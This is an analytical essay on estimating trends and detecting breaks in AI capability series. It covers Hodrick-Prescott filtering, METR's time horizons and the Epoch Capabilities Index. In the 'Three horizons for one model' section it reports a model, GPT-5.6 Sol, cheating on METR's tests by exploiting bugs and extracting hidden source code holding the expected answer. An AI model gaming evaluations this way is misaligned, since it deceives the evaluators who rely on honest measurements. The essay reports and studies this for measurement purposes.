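Porcellotti (2024), in *Real-time Reliable Output Gap Estimates based on a Forecast Augmented Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, appended the median forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters to each edition of the US output data since 1968. The survey adds only five values, for the current quarter and the next four, but Porcellotti reports that they made the HP filter much more reliable in real time. The gain grows with the number of forecasts and shrinks as their errors increase. These effects conflict because, as Blöchl notes, forecasts further ahead have larger errors.

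### A forecast contains a view about the break

The readings 10, 12 and 17 illustrate how extending a series with a forecast can affect the trend estimate after a possible break. Suppose the index had been rising by 2 at each step, so the last reading is 3 above the old trend. Three forecasters explain this gap differently, and each forecasts the next reading. The table gives the HP trend with λ = 1.

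| View of the last reading | Forecast appended | Trend at the last date | Latest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluke, old trend continues | 16 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Level shift of 3 | 19 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| Slope change from 2 to 5 | 22 | 17.1 | 4.2 |
| No forecast | – | 16.6 | 3.7 |

All four slopes come from the same three observations. The forecaster who thinks nothing has changed gets a slope only a little above the old one, while the forecaster who expects an acceleration gets one more than twice as steep as the old one. Neither can cite the result as independent evidence for their initial view, because the result depends partly on that view.

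Forecasts have more influence on the latest trend estimate when the filter is stiffer and more forecasts are added. In the middle of a long series with λ = 1600, later observations carry 47% of the weight in each trend value. If forecasts replace all of those observations at the end of the series, they carry nearly half the weight in the latest estimate.

Extending the series with expert forecasts is not neutral either. Porcellotti cites research showing that professional forecasters update their views too slowly, although this improves about a year after a recession begins. A consensus forecast would therefore tend to hide a recent break. An analyst of an AI series can run the filter twice, extending the series once at the old growth rate and once at the suspected new rate, and report both slopes. If the slopes differ widely, the data are not yet sufficient to tell whether there was a break.

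### Heavier smoothing near the end

Another remedy is to raise the penalty on bending, λ, near the ends of the series, where the filter is too sensitive to single observations. Blöchl chose the increase that brought the filter's behaviour at all dates as close as possible to its behaviour in the middle. In a series of 100 observations, λ is 1600 in the middle, begins to rise 27 steps before the last bend and reaches about 36,600 at that bend. The measure of excess variability at the last date falls from 0.240 to 0.091, and its sum over all dates falls by a third.

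Raising λ near the ends of the series also slows the filter's response to a real change. The final λ is about 23 times the usual one. By the fourth-power rule for rescaling λ, a filter with that value throughout would take about 2.2 times as long to register a change of slope. Part of the gain in stability therefore comes from suppressing recent breaks along with recent noise. Blöchl's scheme also doesn't fit a short series. Twenty observations have only 18 places where the trend can bend, too few for an increase over 27 steps at each end.

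Other researchers have varied λ for the opposite purpose, to allow for structural breaks. Lowering λ at a suspected break date reduces the penalty for a bend there. In both cases the analyst decides in advance where the trend may bend easily, and so again makes an assumption about when a break could have happened.

### One-sided filters and their delay

New observations do not change a one-sided filter's earlier estimates unless the filter has parameters that are re-estimated. However, its estimates either lag behind the trend or keep more of the noise. An average of the latest three observations lags one step behind a steady rise and leaves 33% of the noise variance. A straight line fitted to the same three observations and read at its end does not lag behind a steady rise, but it leaves 83% of the noise variance. The line needs ten observations to reduce that to about 35%. Soon after a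 change of slope, most of those ten come from before the break, so the line lags too.

Liu and colleagues propose applying a one-sided HP filter repeatedly, each time to the residual from the previous pass. They judge the method by how well its trend shows the recessions in US stock prices. But a trend that follows every recession closely also includes more short-lived movement, and because the true trend in stock prices is unknown, we can't check whether it includes too much.

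Hamilton's regression, which forecasts each value from data at least eight quarters old, is one-sided apart from its estimated coefficients. Porcellotti found that it remained the most stable method in real time, even when compared with the HP filter extended by forecasts. But a stable estimate is not necessarily accurate. Hall and Thomson found that the regression's trend in the New Zealand data was close to a copy of the series shifted by eight quarters. An estimate that simply repeated the value from two years ago would need revision only if the data were corrected, but it would not show how fast the series is growing now.

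The delay can also create false signals. Kamber, Morley and Wong (2024) compared several filters on data from the Covid-19 pandemic. Hamilton's method produced a spike in the output gap exactly two years after the pandemic began, because it forecast 2022 output from the collapsed output of 2020. Similarly, a single faulty AI score could produce an apparent surprise in the opposite direction several releases later. In the same data, the HP filter's real-time estimates were highly unreliable in the years just before the pandemic.

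Quast and Wolters (2022), in *Reliable Real-Time Output Gap Estimates Based on a Modified Hamilton Filter*, modified the regression. They argue that the original mutes short cycles, amplifies medium-length ones and leaves noise in the trend. Their version averages the errors of forecasts made 4 to 12 quarters ahead, which keeps the stability of the original and gives a smoother trend. They judge its output gaps more economically meaningful than the HP filter's, based on forecasts of growth and inflation and on comparisons with policy institutions' revised estimates. However, Hall and Thomson found that when it was used to extend the New Zealand series, its forecasts had larger errors than Hamilton's at all three dates.

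The modified version also needs a long series. With four lags and a forecast 12 steps ahead, twenty observations give only five equations for the regression's five coefficients. The regression then normally fits all five equations exactly, so its errors are zero whatever the data look like. The 18 ECI records give only three equations.

### From a hundred observations to twenty

The lopsided weights apply equally to AI series, because they follow from the algebra of the filter and not from any feature of the economy. A model that assumes constant growth will also tend to give too small a margin of error for an AI series after its growth has changed. The three-year wait for the 1973 break is harder to transfer, because it depended on the size of the slowdown relative to the noise. A sharper break in a less noisy series would be accepted sooner. But waiting longer helps only if new observations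 arrive, and AI companies may release few record-setting models in a given year.

The output-gap ratios don't carry over to AI. Economists study the distance from the trend, which is small and changes sign, whereas people who follow AI mostly study the trend's slope, which is clearly positive. A 41% rate of wrong signs for the gap therefore doesn't mean that AI capability might be falling. Revisions to the slope matter when they are large relative to the suspected change in it.

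Data corrections probably matter more for AI series than they did for US output. METR's new task suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and Kimi K2's ECI score changed between editions by about as much as the frontier usually moves in five months. A pseudo-real-time test on the latest edition would miss both changes. Anthropic's successive published estimates of the slope ratio for its own index are more informative about such corrections, because each reflects the data available at the time.

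Short series also make the tests less informative. Even the 128 quarters in the study by Orphanides and van Norden contain only about as much information on the average revision as five independent quarters would, because successive HP revisions have a correlation of 0.93. In a series of twenty, an analyst who starts with the first ten observations gets at most ten revisions, all from overlapping data. The latest revisions will look small because few observations have arrived since those estimates were made. With λ = 1600, an estimate needs ten or eleven later observations to settle, so at most one of the ten estimates would have a settled value for comparison.

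Simulations like those used to check break tests can also show how large revisions would be under each assumption about the break. Revisions caused by new tasks or new benchmark results are harder to simulate, and measuring their past size requires saved copies of each published edition.

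## How fast has METR's time horizon grown?

METR has estimated time horizons for many AI models with both the original version of its measure and version 1.1, so comparing them shows how much the estimated growth depends on the version used.

### A straight line over a chosen window

METR takes the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and fits a least-squares line against release date. The slope gives the doubling time. METR chose this exponential trend because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. The line has no break, so an analyst who suspects that the pace has changed has to refit it over a different period.

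The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR reported doubling times for three starting dates. The table includes confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them, and its last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

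| Models released since | Original edition | Version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 196-day doubling time for version 1.1 mixes old and new estimates, because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR's results file later gave doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, according to a chart by Dror Poleg that covers 26 models up to April 2026. The new models therefore changed the two longer trends very little.

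Choosing a starting date is a form of filtering. Each observation's weight in the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date in the window, so a model released just after the starting date is among the most influential points, while one released a month earlier is excluded. As with a moving average, a long window reduces noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a change. If growth speeds up steadily and releases are evenly spaced, the fitted slope equals the true slope in the middle of the window, not at its end.

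The three doubling times in the table could reflect either growth that keeps accelerating or a single break in the growth rate. Suppose releases were spread evenly from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025, and the horizon doubled every 240 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days after that. A line fitted from 2019 would give a doubling time of 180 days, one from 2023 would give 107 and one from 2024 would give 90.

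In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper's publication. That implies a doubling every three and a half months, but this rate is calculated from only the first and last values, the minimum needed, so an error in either one directly affects it.

The published intervals cover only part of this uncertainty. METR computes them by resampling task families, tasks and runs, so they show how the doubling time might differ with another set of tasks. They do not account for the possibility that companies could have released slightly stronger or weaker models at those dates. METR published no interval for the window since 2024, which suggests the fastest growth.

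### When did the pace change?

Epoch AI estimated the date of the break from the data instead of choosing a starting date in advance. It fitted a segmented regression with joined lines to frontier records, trying 5,000 possible break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. For METR's series, this gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the date roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early example, in September 2024.

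A commentator on an online forum fitted the same kind of joined lines to METR's frontier models and put the change in February or March 2024. That would be half a year before o1-preview, too early for reasoning models to have started it. To test the date, they removed a random fifth of the points several thousand times and refitted the lines. The middle 90% of the dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024, which excludes October 2024. However, these samples share most of their points, so their dates vary less than those from independent samples would. The spread should be about twice as wide under the usual correction.

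The horizons that Epoch AI published with its analysis include 15 frontier records, only six of them from before October 2024. Fitting two joined lines to these values reproduces Epoch AI's result of a break in October 2024, with a slope about 1.4 times as steep afterwards. Moving the break to mid-February 2024 raises the sum of squared residuals by about 30% and lowers the slope ratio to 1.3. With so few points, that difference is too small to rule out February, and by a rough F test any date from about November 2023 to July 2025 is compatible with the data. The two analyses therefore do not contradict each other, and neither can show whether reasoning models caused the speed-up.

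The two methods are nearly the same, so the difference in dates probably comes from the data. Epoch AI used METR's original values, which give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, compared with 320 in version 1.1. Epoch AI's list of frontier models also differs slightly from METR's. METR uses GPT-3.5 as an early point in its trend, but Epoch AI dates that model to September 2023, after GPT-4 had overtaken it.

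The break date can depend heavily on which edition is used. METR's January comparison gives old and new values for six frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the same values in both editions. Two joined lines fitted to these eight models break in early 2025 with the old values and in late 2023 with the new ones, and the slope ratio rises from 1.6 to 1.9. Neither date is precise, because none of the eight models came out between November 2023 and February 2025. But both fits use the same models and release dates, so remeasurement accounts for the entire shift of more than a year.

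### What the new task suite changed

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. It also moved its tests to different software. The horizons of older models mostly fell and those of recent models rose, which made the trend steeper. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, the old values imply a doubling every 159 days and the new ones every 109 days.

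The new software explains little of this. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, each model's horizons were nearly identical. For example, OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different underlying trend. It considers the new suite an improvement overall, but says it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

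For models released since 2023, the new edition raised the estimated growth rate by 26%, compared with 40% for Epoch AI's break. So a change of suite can alter the slope by more than half as much as the break analysts are trying to detect. If analysts join old values for early models to new values for later ones without checking the overlap, they could mistake a difference between the suites for a break.

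### Errors that change the level and errors that change the slope

If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the logged series moves up by a constant and its slope stays the same. The error affects the doubling time only if that factor grows or shrinks along the series.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in human task times affects the trend. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although people differ in speed, some fail, and for some tasks nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not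 test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, the shorter times would make those tasks look easier than they are, and the bias would grow with difficulty.

The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 did affect the slope. METR explains that its program had penalised steep curves when it fitted each AI model's chance of success against task length. This made all the curves slightly too flat, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The January table predates the correction, so it somewhat overstates growth.

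The overstatement has little effect on growth measured over a long window. Cutting the horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. At the 89-day rate, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years, so a cut that rose gradually from zero to 20% over that period would lengthen the doubling time by only about 4 days. Over half a year, the horizon doubles only about twice, so a 20% cut at the end would reduce the apparent growth rate by about a sixth. Errors of this size therefore matter much more for detecting a change in the last few months than for estimating the long-run trend.

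METR also tried other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered the latest values. Alternative curves reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Using only METR's private tasks cut the corrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference equal to more than two months of growth at the 89-day rate. The figure fell mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

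Noise in the human times biases the longest horizons upward. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Many tasks appear very long partly because their times were overestimated. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Correcting for this noise would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by perhaps 25 to 40%, although METR stresses how uncertain that is. METR found no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5, so a correction would mainly flatten the end of the trend.

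### A suite with too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of frontier models' time horizons in 2025. One or two extra successes on those tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably. The essay also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the S-shaped curve that METR fits. A METR researcher replied that quite different curves also give an exponential trend. He thinks the trend arises because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while the models' average scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

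Near the top of the scale, a small error in a model's average score becomes a large error in its time horizon. In the old edition, GPT-5 had an average score of 70% and a horizon of 137 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 75% and 289 minutes. A difference of five percentage points in the score more than doubled the horizon.

By 2026, METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. The Decoder reports that only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR could therefore say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Recording the horizon as exactly 16 hours makes the trend too flat if the true value is higher, while leaving the model out discards the newest evidence. A better method is to treat the observation as censored, so that the fitted trend only has to explain a value of 16 hours or more. However,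 a lower bound cannot show whether growth has sped up.

METR updated the series again in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities still follow an exponential path. The longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer time horizons, but they also change what the series measures for the second time within a year. Separating the effect of the new tasks from a change in growth again requires models tested on both the old and new suites.

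### Three horizons for one model

How METR scores cheating can matter more than any of these choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

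| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 13 months of growth at a doubling time of 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours some four months earlier, so the first value would suggest that growth had stopped, while the second would suggest a doubling about every seven weeks. Leaving out the attempts gives such a wide interval because it removes all data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

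METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This is a sensible way to judge a doubtful measurement, but because METR used the trend to interpret these values, they cannot serve as independent evidence that the trend continued.

### Does ten times the human time mean the same everywhere?

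All of the fits above assume that a doubling of the horizon represents the same progress at every length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models mentioned earlier. Their starting point is a version of METR's curve, in which the chance p that a model solves a task of human length t is given by

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α describes the model's ability, and β, which is the same for all models, describes how quickly success falls with task length. In this formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline cannot fall as tasks get longer, but can be steep in some places and flat in others. The data determine its shape, which is the same for all 26 models.

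The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

A second, more detailed model also showed the flat stretch. In this model, each task's difficulty combines the value that the spline predicts from human time, a deviation shared by related tasks and a deviation specific to that task. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs. Both models estimate more quantities than the straight-line version, so they could have fitted noise. To check, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group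 from the other four. Both models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For some of these AI models, the new horizon lies outside METR's 95% interval.

The consequence for a trend follows from the formula. A model's horizon h is the length at which p is one half, so f(log₂ h) = α/β. If ability changes over time, then

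growth rate of log₂ h = (growth rate of α/β) / (slope of f at log₂ h)

Where f is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Suppose that f has a slope of 0.25 between 2 and 30 minutes and a slope of 1 elsewhere, and that α/β rises by 2 a year. The horizon then doubles every six weeks between 2 and 30 minutes and every six months outside that range. A break test would find an acceleration and then a slowdown, although ability grew at a constant rate.

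METR's published series does not contain this distortion. Its method assumes a straight line instead of the spline, and when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of ability on a suitable scale, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). A slope change in METR's chart is therefore best read as a change in how fast ability on this suite is growing. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can do may not have changed by the same amount.

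The distinction matters for the break that Epoch AI dated to October 2024. In the values it used, the frontier entered the flat stretch with GPT-4 in March 2023 and was near the end of that stretch, at 29.6 minutes, with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Measured in human time with the spline, growth would have been faster than METR's chart suggests before that month and closer to the chart's rate afterwards. The speed-up would then be smaller than 40%, and growth might even have slowed. The flat stretch cannot explain the acceleration in ability, but it means that the size and direction of the break depend on the scale.

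Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Their models leave out release dates, so their method did not assume the trend. They doubt that equal steps on the chart represent equal progress, and they see no reason for the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay close to linear for tasks longer than those in the present suite. If the relationship is flatter or steeper there, the horizon's growth rate could change again even if ability kept growing at the same rate.

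## Did the Epoch Capabilities Index speed up in 2024?

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, so a speed-up in the ECI would suggest faster progress over a wider range of skills. Epoch AI found a speed-up of about 90% in the spring of 2024, more than twice the 40% it found in METR's series. The estimate of the new pace is fairly firm, but that of the old pace depends on a few models, most of them poorly measured.

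### One scale for models and benchmarks

The index uses a version of item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different tests. Each person has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. Ho and colleagues apply this to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As introduced earlier, an AI model's expected score is σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They choose the values that bring expected scores closest to actual ones, with a small penalty on large values. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

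Models can be compared even if they share no benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the first and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, so its capability is one unit above the first's difficulty and one unit below the second's. The second benchmark is therefore two units harder. Model C takes only the second and scores 50%, so it is two units more capable than A.

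The comparison between models A and C depends entirely on model B. If B then does well on a newly added benchmark, the fit raises its estimate of B's capability. Because B scored only 27% on the second benchmark, the fit also raises its estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and C's capability, although nobody has retested C. Such changes can reorder the top models. In the edition with data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In the September 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.06 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.31.

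The scores cannot determine the scale's unit or zero, because doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves all expected scores unchanged, as does adding a constant to every C and D. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep these values as the set of benchmarks grows.

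The index fixes GPT-5's score at 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The two models came out 413 days apart, so the index always rises by 17.7 points a year between them. If new results suggest that GPT-5's lead is larger than it seemed, the lead stays at 20 points and every other gap shrinks, which makes growth before June 2024 look slower.

### The break in April 2024

To get more data from before the suspected break, Epoch AI refitted the index with models from before 2023, some of which had only three benchmark results. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of them frontier records. A segmented regression with joined lines put the break at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85.

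Two lines fit better than one by the BIC, which is 47.0 with the break and 50.4 without it. However, the stricter version that counts three parameters per break would give 49.8 with the break, which is almost no improvement. Epoch AI also resampled the frontier records 2,000 times with replacement, and two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. From a similar resampling, it derived 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date.

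Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, many of which have very wide intervals. Four of the six records before the break are that old, and their 90% intervals are 18 to 33 points wide, compared with about 4 for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the early data. Refitting its published scores supports that claim about whether there was a break, but not about how large it was. The table keeps the break at 8 April 2024 and varies only the earliest records.

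| Records in the fit | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, from December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| The 13 from GPT-4 onwards | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| The same 13 plus LLaMA-65B | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, beat it by only 0.8 points almost a year later, so a fit that starts with GPT-4 shows almost no growth before the break. Meta's LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 17 points less. It counts as a record only if the data start in 2023, because it then has no earlier model to beat. Including it makes growth before the break look four times as fast. Ho and colleagues, whose main data also start in 2023, found that growth was 1.95 times as fast after the break as before it, so their frontier probably includes a weak early model like LLaMA-65B.

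The pace after the break is nearly the same in all three fits. Nearly all the uncertainty about the speed-up comes from the pace before the break, and data on new AI models can do little to reduce it.

One data correction matters less. The edition used in this analysis has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.32. The September 2026 edition separates two versions, one from May with 127.17 and one from September 2024 with 132.69. The earlier edition may therefore have dated Google's higher score about four months too early, placing it just after the estimated break. If that record is removed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record instead, the best break date moves by less than a month, and the slope ratio rises to about 2.

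### How soon would the index reveal a doubling?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with a known acceleration date. They drew model release dates at random and set each model's capability using a rising line that became steeper at a chosen date, plus random noise. Benchmark difficulty rose at the original rate throughout. The paper's example used 30 benchmarks and 600 models released over ten years. The researchers simulated scores for each model on a quarter of the benchmarks and dropped scores very close to 0% or 100%.

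The researchers then analyzed these scores as they would real ones. They estimated the capabilities, identified the frontier records and fitted two lines with an unknown break date. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio exceeded a threshold, which they set at 2 for real data.

With baseline noise, a twofold speed-up was detected within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models sped up. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference, with a fourfold speed-up detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

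However, the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of synthetic series that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI's short account mentions the quick detection but not the false alarms. False alarms also matter for Anthropic, which used a slope ratio from its own version of the index as a risk measure.

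The quick detection and the false alarms probably have the same cause. A slope estimated from two or three months of data is so imprecise that the ratio can easily exceed 2 by chance, whether or not the pace has changed. This would also explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little.

Detecting a speed-up would probably take longer with real data than with the synthetic models, which arrive at a rate of 60 a year and all lie close to the trend, because most real models are well below the frontier when they come out. The 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September 2026 edition came out 53 days apart on average, and their scores scatter by about 1.2 points around a straight line. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap between the frontier and the old line would widen by about 2 points with each new record. Based on the earlier calculation for segmented regression,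 it would take about four new records, or seven months, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores and got a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold. Including data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The method would therefore not have flagged a speedup in 2024, even with more than a year of later data.

### Eight curves and four measures

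The segmented fit compares a sudden change with no change at all, but growth may also have sped up gradually. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested more possibilities on four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, version 1.1
- an index of mathematics built from several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems

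It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. A third was either one line or two lines with a break, whichever had the lower BIC. The other five accelerated smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola rises fastest and reaches infinity at a finite date.

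Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each, until the data ran out. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff. A shorter horizon would hardly test a forecast, and a longer one would leave too little data to test it on.

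The winning curve might have come first only because of a single observation, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out each observation in turn. When it had converted the series to daily values, it left out each block of 10% of the data instead. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

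Three of the four measures showed an acceleration, and across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. The separate lines have an advantage over the smooth curves because they use the analyst's knowledge of which models are reasoning models. The three measures also overlap, since the mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI and all three lean towards mathematics and programming. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

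On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break.

### Why the best curve leaves the current pace uncertain

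For each measure, several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best one, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not give a precise growth rate. Curves with different slopes at the end can fit the same data almost equally well. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 16 points a year for two more. The quadratic that best fits these four years stays within 1.5 points of the true path, which is less than the margin of error of most frontier scores. But at the end of the four years, the quadratic is rising by 19.5 points a year instead of 16, so it is 3.2 points too high six months later and 6.4 points too high after a year.

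Forecasts can tell such curves apart, but only with enough forecast periods that don't overlap. The 22 months from June 2024 to April 2026 contain only three full six-month periods. Adding one observation at a time produces more comparisons, but most of them share the same later data. One unusually strong model can therefore improve the score of every fast-growing curve in several comparisons at once.

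By September 2026, Epoch AI had fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and another to ten record-setting models without reasoning. The first line rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. If the errors are independent, the scatter around the first line implies a standard error of about 0.6 points a year in its slope, so only mild curvature or a mild later break could go unnoticed over the whole period. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

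The most recent months provide weak evidence of a slowdown. The September edition includes data up to mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5, but no model in it beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48. However, 104 days once passed between two records, and the 90% prediction interval for a new record in mid-August began at 161.2, below Fable 5's score.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

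The estimated break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The 90% interval also ends before the release, in August. The estimate may be early partly because the two fitted lines have to join. On the day of the release, the September 2026 trend for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the trend for other models. Joined lines cannot jump, so the steeper line has to start earlier to fit such a gap.

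But models without reasoning also improved faster from the spring of 2024. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, according to the September edition. A line fitted to the eight records from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 rises by about 11 points a year. The figure of 6 points a year in Epoch AI's comparison is an average over this faster period and the flat year before it. Reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as the 11 points a year.

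The introduction of reasoning therefore explains the jump better than the whole change in slope. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The index can't separate their effects.

### Could the bend come from the scale?

All these fits assume that one ECI point represents the same amount of progress across the scale. The data don't guarantee this, because the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve σ. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, improvements from 27% to 50% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. Another curve would keep the models in the same order but space them differently.

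Steady growth can appear to change pace when it is measured on an uneven scale, as the flat stretch among METR's tasks showed. An uneven scale would explain the 2024 break only if a point below about 128 represented almost twice as much progress as a point above it.

The choice of benchmarks could produce such a distortion. Developers design benchmarks to separate the models of their time, and many released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. One critic estimates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. A rise in score from 27% to 73% means two units of progress if the slope is 1, but only one unit if the slope is 2. If the fit underestimates the slopes of newer benchmarks, it therefore overstates recent progress. The penalty on large values pulls the slope estimates down, which makes this error more likely.

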